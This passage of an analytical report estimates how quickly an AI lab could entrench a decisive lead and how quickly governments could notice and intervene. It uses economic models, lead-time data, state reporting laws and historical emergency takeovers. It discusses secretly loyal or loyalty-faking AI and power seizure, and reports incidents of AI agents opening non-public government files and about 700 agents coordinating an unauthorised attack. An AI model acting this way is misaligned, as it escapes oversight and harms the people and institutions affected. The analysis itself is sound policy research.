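The argument has three risk factors, which assume different things about institutions.

| Risk factor | What it means | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | AI systems that replace staff or soldiers openly obey one leader. | Governments or armed forces already use AI in place of people, and let one person's orders override other safeguards. |
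| Secret loyalty | AI systems appear to serve an institution but work for someone else. | Governments or armed forces adopt these systems, and their tests miss the hidden loyalty. |
| Exclusive access | A few people control AI that surpasses everyone else's at strategy, cyber operations and weapons design. | One project is far ahead, or a few people control the leading projects. Institutions need not have adopted AI. |

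Singular loyalty is mainly useful to a head of state, who already has formal authority over the armed forces. A chief executive could demand it only inside the company. Exclusive access is much easier for a lab, which has it by default. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect access to narrow further as rising costs drive out competitors and AI replaces the researchers who now use the best models. A few executives might gain abilities that nobody outside the company knew about.

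Secretly loyal AI could in principle give a lab control of forces that it did not build. If one generation of AI helped to train the next, the loyalty could pass down to systems that an army used. But the army would first have to buy those systems, test them and put them into service. On the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that someone might invent a better test five years later, apply it to a stored copy of the model and expose the plan. He also expects military equipment to run on hundreds of specialised AI systems, which a lab could not control just by controlling its main model.

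Davidson was also asked whether a head of state could stage a coup with exclusive access alone. He called it "a lot less clear" and said it depended on the more science-fictional claims about what superintelligence could do with a few automated factories. The doubt applies even more to a company, which starts without an army or public office.

One of Forethought's scenarios involves a company that automates its own workforce, invents years' worth of technology in months, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of small drones. The scenario is coherent, but the company's advantage comes from factories that it builds in plain sight, and the scenario assumes that the government waits until they are finished. Forethought expects AI from a single project to do more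 military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. But AI speeds up research more than it speeds up the rest of the work, so we can't infer much from this forecast about how long the factories would take to build.

Success in a coup may also depend more on expectations than on force. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers try to end up on the winning side, so a small force can win if everyone believes it already has. A seizure of power could therefore be very fast, but it could also be fragile. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. AI workers might remove the need for public cooperation, but replacing lorry drivers and electricians would take robots as well as software.

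### When does an economic lead last?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, examines when an early lead becomes self-reinforcing and when it fades. It models two competing economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware available to run it. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which its initial advantages fade.

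When hardware is plentiful and the head start is over, two equations describe the gaps in quality, *x*, and use, *z*, both measured in logarithms:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

The two λ terms describe how each gap would change by itself. Imitation makes λ negative, and a value of −0.14 would halve a gap in about five years. A positive λ_x means better AI speeds up its own improvement, as in an intelligence explosion. β measures how strongly wider use improves the AI, for example by producing data, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

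A lead can grow even when both λ terms are negative. This happens if

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

Suppose both gaps would shrink at a rate of 20% a year, so the right-hand side is 0.04. The lead fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, since their product is 0.01, but compounds if both are 0.3, which gives 0.09. When hardware is scarce, investment creates a similar loop, in which the leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI and learns from it. A chip shortage can then protect the leader, as long as the leader reinvests enough of its income.

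Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time and picking most of the inputs at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of the runs, the two economies converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In the rest, they diverged so slowly that the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

The runs that reached a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to do so, and 96% of them had an intelligence explosion. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, 46% of runs reached a 100-fold gap with a three-month head start, and 62% did with a two-year head start. The share of runs that converged hardly changed. Whether a lead lasted depended on the feedback, while the head start mainly affected how fast the lead grew.

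These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The model draws λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs, roughly 2,500, assume an intelligence explosion from the outset. Of these, 1,942 (nearly 80%) ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with 82 (about 5%) of the other 1,500 or so. It is more useful to conclude that a lead usually becomes enormous if AI progress feeds on itself, but rarely does within 20 years otherwise.

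Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A strong effort to restrict the leader's chips and supply chains prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% with one. Acting earlier helped either way.

A lab would be in a weaker position than Sytsma's leader. The model compares whole economies, and a lab is one company inside an economy whose government can tax it, regulate it or break it up. The model leaves out such responses and assumes that AI can do all human work and that its owners can rely on it. Sytsma also says that even a 100-fold economic advantage need not give the leader coercive power. A lab might not need to be 100 times as rich as anyone else, but an exit that relied on economic growth alone would probably take years, even after a fast takeoff.

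### How long are today's leads?

If making a lead secure takes years, the lab has to stay ahead for years, or at least stop others from catching up. Current leads are much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports Epoch AI's data. A new model has taken the lead 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

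*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, Epoch AI, 2026) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI puts the frontier's average pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, although the services that host open models may make them look worse than they are. A lag of four to eight months would fit all these figures. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

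Greater resources have not made leads last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and that private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Chinese developers stayed close anyway, partly because AI became much cheaper to develop.

All of these comparisons use released models. A lab and its rivals might each have much better models deployed internally, so a lab could easily be wrong about its own lead.

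As in Bostrom's example, a takeoff would turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose a rival automates its research some weeks or months after the leader does. The leader moves at three times the recent overall pace in the middle takeoff estimated earlier, and at nine times in the fast one. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be when the rival's takeoff began, measured by how long that much progress would take at the recent pace. It assumes the leader's pace stays steady.

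| Lead when the takeoff starts | Middle takeoff (12 months) | Fast takeoff (4 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | about 5 months of progress | over 14 months of progress |
| 4 months | 1 year of progress | 3 years of progress |

The lead in time stays at four months if the rival follows the same path at the same speed, however large the gap in capability becomes. A leader that has just finished its takeoff therefore has about four months before someone else has equally good AI. More chips would give it longer, as would steps that Forethought warns about, such as lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. Otherwise, the lab would have to make its lead secure within those four months.

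Theft could leave a lab with much less time. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them gets the results of the training without paying for it. They would still need chips to run the model and continue the research, so a state with large data centres would benefit more than a criminal group. Rivals would gain less from leaked research ideas, because they would still have to train a model themselves. Using a model only internally offers some protection, since competitors cannot train their own systems on its answers, but it does not protect against spies or departing employees.

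### What the lab depends on

During conversion the lab needs computing power every day, and a state can easily disrupt the supply. Many labs rent at least part of their computing power from cloud companies. These companies have other customers and government contracts to protect, so they would have little reason to defy a lawful order to cut off one client. A lab that owns its data centres still needs electricity from a grid that someone else operates, and replacements for chips that wear out.

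A lab is also vulnerable because it depends on banks and employees. If its accounts were frozen, it could not pay for power, rent or salaries, even if it had superhuman AI. Its staff can resign, talk to officials or refuse to take part. The lab could reduce this risk by replacing employees with AI, but then fewer people would be able to notice if the AI was doing something wrong.

At present speeds, a lab would take a long time to become independent. According to Sytsma's sources, a data centre takes between 15 months and five and a half years to build, and a chip factory takes between two and a half and six and a half years. Superhuman AI could improve the plans and robots could speed up construction, but someone would have to make the robots first. Moving abroad would only put the lab within reach of a different government.

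Dependence can also work in the lab's favour. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces used its AI for essential work, shutting the lab down would hurt the country as well. A government might then hesitate, or settle for controlling the lab instead of closing it. This gives the lab some bargaining power, but its position would still be far from secure, because the government could take over the data centres and keep the service running.

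### The time it takes to check the AI

To secure its lead, a lab must also control its AI. Forethought notes that people might seize power with an AI that only pretends to be loyal, then lose that power when the AI takes over. The time needed to secure a lead therefore includes time for safety checks, and a lab that skips them may appear secure for only a few months.

On AXRP, host Daniel Filan suggested that this danger might deter a lab from attempting a coup. He said a company able to build an AI with a secret loyalty should worry that its AI already has one of its own, and that executives with comfortable lives might not accept even a 5% chance of disaster. Davidson replied that the company could have better tests than anyone outside it, and that a lab already willing to deploy its AI widely had presumably accepted most of the risk. He agreed that real concern about misalignment would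 slow a company down.

AI could run millions of tests in parallel, so testing might be quick. Interpreting the results is harder to speed up, because a lab cannot rely on a system's own claims to be loyal. People would have to understand the evidence, perhaps with help from an older model that they trusted more, but that model might miss what the newer one was doing. If the tests revealed a serious fault, the lab might have to retrain the model. A training run currently takes three months, so one failed check would use up most of a four-month lead. A lab that believed a rival was close behind would be under great pressure to call the fault minor.

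### A short and a long estimate

The two estimates below are judgments. Nobody has measured a conversion, and the only firm figures in them are today's training and construction times.

| Step | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the AI is under control | 2 months | 6 months |
| Stopping or outpacing rivals | 1 month | during the next step |
| Making the position permanent | 3 months | 54 months |
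| **Total** | **6 months** | **5 years** |

In the short case, the AI passes its checks the first time and the lab needs no new factories. Governments either accept the lab's position within a few months or have already handed over so much of their work and their armed forces to AI that a lead in software is enough to stop them from acting. Even then, securing the lead takes longer than the four months by which open models trail, so the lab would have to hold back its rivals before its own position was secure.

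In the long case, the lab has to retrain its model after one failed check and then needs an industrial base of its own. The 54 months are the midpoint of the range for building a chip factory. The lab could save time by starting some of this work during the takeoff, and advanced robots could save more. A power shortage or a dispute with a foreign supplier could add years.

A lab whose government opposed it would probably need closer to five years than to six months. Six months could be enough only if officials consented quickly or had already given up most of their means of resistance, and a lab can't bring about either just by having better AI.

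## How soon would a government notice?

Officials cannot resist a lab, or agree to its plans, until they know what it has built. The detection lag has two parts: the time it takes someone in government to learn the facts, and the further time it takes someone with influence to understand what they mean. Suppose a lab finds in March that its newest model can run the whole research programme unaided. In April an official hears that the lab has a very strong coding model in-house, which is true but similar to what every lab says. In June a better-briefed colleague works out what the model has been doing. The lag is three months, one for the government to hear about the model and two more to understand its significance.

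A government may well take longer to notice than to act. An order needs a legal basis and a few people who agree, and officials can prepare both in advance. Noticing depends on information that the lab may prefer to keep to itself, and on busy people taking a strange claim seriously.

### Models that never leave the lab

When a lab releases a model, regulators can learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, even if the lab tells them nothing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that regulators lack these sources when a lab uses a model only internally. The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time, and with medicines, where companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

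The models that matter most in a takeoff are also the ones labs have most reason to keep internal. Kwon and Casper note that staff often use versions that comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to change experimental code and launch training runs, which an AI would need to do a lab's research. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, economic and strategic incentives may soon lead labs to keep many more systems entirely in-house.

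There may be no particular day on which a lab has something to report. A released model has a version number and a date, but engineers can change an internal one continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a lab assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but because no single change met the lab's own criteria for telling anyone, even an honest lab could miss the point at which it had something to report.

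Regulators also need information about a system to show that they have authority over it, but they may have no power to demand that information until they have shown their authority. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. It would let officials demand a lab's code, training data and model weights, but only if they already knew which lab to ask. Its ban on deploying systems that break the rules would apply only once a system left the developer's custody. A company could run a very capable system internally for years, and officials would find out only if an employee spoke up or the company released it.

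### The official channels

By late 2026 seven formal arrangements could tell an American government something about frontier models, the most capable ones that labs build.

| Channel | Binding? | Speed of reporting | Unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Only those a lab offers |
| Tests by the government's AI institute | No | Whenever a lab supplies a model | Only those a lab supplies |
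| California's SB 53 | Yes | Incidents within 15 days; risk summaries about every three months | Yes, in summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Incidents within 72 hours; risk summaries about every three months | Yes, in summary |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yes, from January 2027 | Incidents within 72 hours; risk summaries about every three months; yearly audits from 2028 | Yes, in summary |
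| White House accord of September 2026 | No | No reports to the government | Yes, but only the company sees the results |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Perhaps days, if the evaluators may talk to officials | Probably |

The federal channels are all voluntary. Under the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to work with the labs to design a framework for access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". A lab can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and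 Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order explicitly rules out its use to create a licensing or preclearance requirement.

The 30-day period is counted back from a planned release, so it never starts if a lab plans no release. A lab may ask officials to examine a model still under development, but nobody can require it to. The order also covers only hacking ability, so a model could be excellent at AI research and still fall below the threshold. In practice, both skills depend heavily on programming, so a model good enough to automate a lab's research would probably meet it if officials could test the model.

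The White House had finalised the framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but had still not published the text in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore cannot check what the labs agreed to show. In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed ways to strengthen the order in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), calling for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

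The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI institute, has the best federal view of unreleased models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let it test models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Edwards (2026) explained in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often supply versions with few or no safeguards and that evaluators can work in classified settings.

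CAISI still sees only what the labs bring it. Its evaluators check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and they could test it thoroughly without asking how much of the lab's own research it does. The centre also has no permanent legal standing. Tom's Hardware reports that one director lost the job after four days, at a time when White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. Leaders with so little job security may find it hard to bring the White House unwelcome news.

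*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and after release. They also promised an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the findings of both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditors and that there is no single testing method. The accord might help a lab's directors notice a decisive development sooner, but none of these four measures would inform the government.

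The audits soon drew criticism. In November, Desai (2026) wrote in *Schellman CEO* of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

The main federal addition since then is the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so by around the start of February 2027. The report could help officials understand what labs tell them, but the force has no announced power to make labs disclose more.

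Embedded evaluators could notice much faster. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator with access to internal models might notice a sudden jump in capabilities within days. But the evaluators would be third parties, not officials, and could tell the government only if the terms of their access allowed it. A lab that had decided on a private exit could also end the arrangement, though doing so would itself be a warning.

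### What the state laws require

The state laws are the only binding channels, and all three cover internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a lab with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The lab must do this every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a lab needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

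Illinois has copied the three-month summaries and added an independent audit, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. The lab must send the audit report to the state within 30 days of receiving it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, puts the first audits in 2028. Audits are annual, so a lab could start and finish a twelve-month takeoff between two of them.

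Even quarterly reports are slow compared with a takeoff. A development equally likely to happen on any day of the quarter would be reported six weeks later on average, and up to three months later.

| Takeoff | Progress in six weeks | Progress in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (4 months) | over 13 months' worth | 27 months' worth |
| Middle (12 months) | 4½ months' worth | 9 months' worth |

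The figures use the steady takeoff speeds estimated earlier, nine and three times the recent pace. They leave out the time officials would need to read and understand a report.

The summaries may not contain the news anyway. Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York ask for summaries rather than test results, and that officials cannot independently verify them. A more basic problem is that the summaries concern catastrophic risk, which both laws define as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with weapons of mass destruction, acting criminally without human supervision, or escaping control. A lab that believed its new automated researchers were safe could honestly report a low risk and say little about their capabilities.

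Incident reports arrive faster, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit in all three states is 24 hours. But a takeoff is not an incident in the legal sense. In California and New York, a critical safety incident requires one of four things:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury
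- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk

A well-behaved model that does a year of research in a month meets none of these conditions.

A lab's reports must then reach somebody who can act on them. They go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, the financial regulator in New York, and an emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois. New York's officials may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governments. California's law provides for sending incident reports and employees' complaints to the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries, which the Office of Emergency Services must restrict to staff with a specific need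 to know.

Employees could alert a government sooner than any of these reports. Under California law, staff who manage the risk of critical incidents can tell a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, and their lab may not punish them for it. Other researchers have to rely on older, more general whistleblower protections. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent of California's rule in New York's act. Such protection helps only if an employee thinks something is wrong, and people who joined a lab because they wanted it to win might see a decisive breakthrough as good news.

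California's fines are also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Such a fine would hardly matter to a lab about to secure a lead over every government, although lying to officials could bring other legal trouble.

### Two incidents from 2026

Two cases involving OpenAI show how long news of an AI system's behaviour can take to get out. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own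 on 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

| Interval | Medicare | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the incident until OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 44 to 74 days | 9 days |
| From then until OpenAI told the Australian government | 10 to 40 days | not applicable |
| From the start until the government (Medicare) or the public (Hugging Face) knew of the incident | 84 days | 5 days |

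The Medicare ranges are wide because the reported discovery date is only "August". Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it, so the public knew about it before OpenAI knew who was responsible. The Australian government apparently had to wait for OpenAI to tell it. An internal breakthrough would be more like the Medicare case, except that there might be no victim.

Faster reporting rules would have changed little in the Medicare case. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it would not have shortened the six to ten weeks before OpenAI found out. The case would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident anyway, because it involved opening private files and caused no deaths or enormous damage.

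A lab would probably notice a research breakthrough sooner than it would notice a stray agent, because it tests its new models closely and its own engineers would see their work getting faster. The more relevant number is therefore the 10 to 40 days that OpenAI took to tell a government about an incident it already knew about. The incident was embarrassing, but OpenAI had little to gain from hiding it for long. A lab that expected officials to take away its lead would have a stronger reason to delay telling them.

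Details of the Hugging Face attack also came out later than the first news of it. METR published its investigation on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had identified its agents. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, using a message board that nobody had authorised. Until then, an official could have known about the attack without knowing that hundreds of AI systems had coordinated it.

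### The comparison with early 2020

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner compares the government's likely response to AI with the response to Covid-19 in early 2020, when governments ignored the virus and then acted within weeks. The dates of the US response to Covid-19 mostly fit his account.

| Date | Event | Days since the first warning |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The World Health Organization learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. | 0 |
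| 30 January 2020 | The WHO declares an international emergency. | 30 |
| 31 January | The US government declares a public health emergency and announces a ban on most foreign travellers who have recently been in China. | 31 |
| 25 February | A senior official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tells Americans to expect the virus to spread in their communities. | 56 |
| 13 March | President Trump declares a national emergency. | 73 |
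| 16 March | The White House asks Americans to avoid groups of more than ten, and San Francisco Bay Area counties order residents to stay at home. | 76 |

Officials took far longer to understand the problem than to act on it, whichever of two dates we choose for when the government understood. If it was 25 February, when one of its own experts said publicly what was coming, recognition took eight weeks and major measures followed in less than three. If it was 13 March, when the president treated the virus as a national emergency, recognition took over ten weeks and the measures took three days.

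The travel ban came after only a month, so "ignored" is a little too strong. But the ban was a familiar measure aimed at a foreign problem. Officials might first respond to a takeoff in a similar way, by tightening export rules or security at data centres while the lab carried on with its research.

The comparison may also overstate how well governments would respond to a lab. In 2020 they had daily case counts, a United Nations agency raising the alarm and, by early March, pictures of overwhelmed Italian hospitals. A lab's internal model would produce no comparable warning signs. A late response to the pandemic still helped, because keeping people apart reduces infections at any stage, but an order to a lab could be worthless if it arrived after the lab had become able to refuse.

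On the other hand, COVID-19 infections were doubling every few days in March 2020, so an AI takeoff that lasts a year would give officials more chances to notice. Many officials have also had years of warnings about AI, and the public gets monthly updates on its progress, which nobody was providing about the new coronavirus before it reached Wuhan.

### Would a breakthrough really be a surprise?

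Officials who read the newspapers already know what the leading AI labs are trying to build and roughly when they hope to finish. Kwon and Casper note that Altman has publicly set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic publishes estimates of how much of its research is now led by AI, and prominent scientists have warned publicly of an intelligence explosion. This openness is almost the opposite of what Bostrom imagined, which was a secret project disguised as ordinary software work.

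This is a good reply to the idea that a takeoff would come without warning. Officials who expect automated research need less time to understand the news when it comes. They could also draft orders, train staff and decide in advance which measurements would worry them. Such publicity could prevent much of the kind of delay that the United States suffered in February 2020.

But officials could expect an advance without knowing that a lab had already made it. Labs choose what to publish. They have good commercial reasons to announce progress while they need investors, customers and recruits, but a lab close to a decisive lead would have new reasons to stop announcing it. Officials could treat a sudden silence as a warning, but only if they had been following the figures closely enough to notice it. Even without secrecy, a monthly figure could be badly out of date in a fast takeoff, when a month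 would bring nine months' worth of progress.

Constant announcements can also make the important one harder to recognise. Meta's AI chief has already declared that superintelligence is arriving. Business Standard reports that on the day of the White House accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and asked for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. Officials who read a memo warning that a lab now has super intelligence might therefore think it refers to ordinary AI, such as chatbots.

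About three months seems the best single guess for how long a government would take to notice a decisive model that stays inside a lab. Several of the delays above are close to that: 84 days for Medicare, eight to ten weeks for Covid-19 and up to three months for a state summary. They measure different things, so the agreement is partly luck. The lag could be as short as two weeks if evaluators already worked in the lab, could speak freely to officials and had a contact who understood them. It could last a year if the lab kept quiet, its staff stayed loyal and officials saw only summaries that described the risk as low. With a three-month lag, officials would have one month left in a four-month takeoff, or nine in a twelve-month takeoff, before the lab's AI was far beyond human researchers.

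## How fast have executives taken control of companies in emergencies?

Once officials understand what a lab has built, they still have to decide what to do, find a legal basis and issue an order that the lab obeys. No government has done this to a lab during a takeoff, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

The table lists eight interventions by democratic governments. The first warning is the earliest clear public sign of the problem that led to the order. The trigger is the event after which officials could hardly wait any longer. The last column gives the first day the order changed anything in practice.

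| Case | First serious warning | Trigger | Order | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways | Late 1916: severe shortage of freight cars | 5 December 1917: the regulator urges Congress to have the railways run as one system | 26 December 1917 | 28 December |
| US banks | 11 December 1930: the Bank of United States fails | 14 February 1933: Michigan closes its banks | 6 March 1933 | 6 March |
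| US steel mills | 18 December 1951: the union gives notice of a strike | 4 April 1952: the union sets the strike for 9 April | 8 April 1952 | Midnight that night |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (US mortgage companies) | November 2007: both report large losses | 11 July 2008: investors dump their shares | 6 September 2008 | 7 September |
| AIG (US insurer) | 11 February 2008: AIG discloses a serious weakness in its accounts | 15 September 2008: rating agencies downgrade it | 16 September 2008 | 16 September |
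| General Motors (ventilators) | 31 January 2020: public health emergency | 13 March 2020: national emergency | 27 March 2020 | 17 April: first deliveries to hospitals |
| Gazprom Germania (gas, Germany) | Autumn 2021: unusually little gas in its German stores | 1 April 2022: its Russian owner says it has given up the company | 4 April 2022 | 4 April |
| Nexperia (chips, Netherlands) | 2 December 2024: the US restricts exports to its Chinese owner | 29 September 2025: the US extends such restrictions to subsidiaries | 30 September 2025 | 30 September |

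The eight cases only partly fit the common impression that governments ignore a problem for months or years and then act within hours or days. The gap between warning and order was typically six to ten months, though it ranged from eight weeks for General Motors to more than two years for the banks. Four of the orders came within four days of the trigger, but the other four took two to eight weeks.

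These gaps also depend on which event counts as the trigger. The bank order came 20 days after Michigan closed its banks, but less than two days after Franklin Roosevelt became president. Anyone choosing the trigger in hindsight will be tempted to pick the last dramatic event before the order, which makes governments look faster than they were.

### Closing the banks in 1933

When Michigan's governor closed the state's banks, people elsewhere hurried to withdraw their money, and one state after another imposed restrictions. Officials in Washington had found that the president might be able to close every bank in the country under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War law that allowed him to regulate dealings in gold and currency.

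President Herbert Hoover hesitated because his attorney general was unsure that the law gave the president enough authority, and because he wanted Roosevelt, the president-elect, to endorse the step publicly. Roosevelt would not share responsibility for decisions he did not yet control. The Federal Reserve Board was still urging Hoover to act on his last night in office, but he refused.

Roosevelt took office at noon on Saturday 4 March. In the early hours of Monday he used the same law to close the banks for four days. Hoover's Treasury officials had stayed on to help, so Roosevelt could build on their work. The bankers kept their jobs, but they could no longer pay out deposits or gold.

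The government could close the banks on the first day, but it could not tell which were sound. Officials needed another week to sort them, and Congress had to pass a new law, before the first banks reopened on 13 March. An order to a lab might work similarly. Officials can tell a company to stop without understanding much about its work, but they need to know far more to decide what it can safely restart.

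### Buying control of AIG in 2008

American International Group (AIG) had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage investments. If its credit rating fell, it would have to give those firms billions of dollars as security. The three main rating agencies downgraded it on Monday 15 September, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. By Tuesday AIG was nearly out of cash.

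No federal official had the power to take over AIG. States regulated its insurance business, and the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, did not supervise it. But a law from the 1930s let the Fed lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances". On Tuesday the Fed's board approved a loan of up to $85 billion, in return for a stake of almost 80% and a new chief executive. AIG's directors had a few hours to choose between this offer and bankruptcy. They accepted, and the first money arrived that night.

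The government got control of AIG in a day because the company needed a loan that nobody else would provide. A lab that had just made a breakthrough would probably have plenty of investors, so officials could not count on the same leverage.

The Fed did not know on the first day how much AIG would lose, and the government's total commitment grew to about $182 billion. The government also depended on some of the people who had caused the losses. In March 2009 AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses to staff at the unit responsible for the worst of them. The public was furious, but the company argued that it needed these people to unwind trades that few others understood. A government that took over a lab would similarly depend on the lab's researchers.

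### Freezing decisions at Nexperia in 2025

Nexperia, which is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that go into almost every car. In June 2025, according to documents an Amsterdam court later published, American officials told the Dutch that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would almost certainly have to leave for the company to escape new export restrictions. The restrictions took effect on 29 September.

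The next day Vincent Karremans, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, used the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law that no minister had applied in this way before. He cited serious failings in the company's management and a risk that Europe would lose important technology. His ministry denied that the United States had pushed it to act.

For a year, Nexperia would need Karremans's permission to move assets or intellectual property, change its operations or replace managers. Normal production could continue, and he did not take shares or send in officials to run the factories. He left the chief executive in place, but other executives asked the Amsterdam court to suspend the chief executive, and it did so on 1 October.

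The order took effect immediately in Nijmegen but had much less force in China, where Nexperia packaged most of its chips. China banned Nexperia's exports from the country on 4 October, and the Chinese subsidiary told its employees they could disregard instructions from the Dutch head office. Carmakers warned they might have to stop production. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after signing it, but the head office and the Chinese subsidiary remained in dispute.

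Existing managers kept running most of the other companies too. In 1952 the secretary of commerce asked the presidents of the steel companies to stay on as operating managers for the United States. The railways kept most of their managers under a federal director-general, William McAdoo, who was also secretary of the treasury. Germany's network regulator took over all voting rights in Gazprom Germania and could dismiss its directors, but it could not make Russia deliver gas. Russia imposed sanctions on the company in May 2022 and cut off its supply.

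The order to General Motors may have barely affected the timing, because the company was already preparing to build ventilators with a smaller manufacturer when President Trump signed the order.

### Which powers could reach an AI lab?

An American president could use the Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers or export controls against a lab without waiting for Congress.

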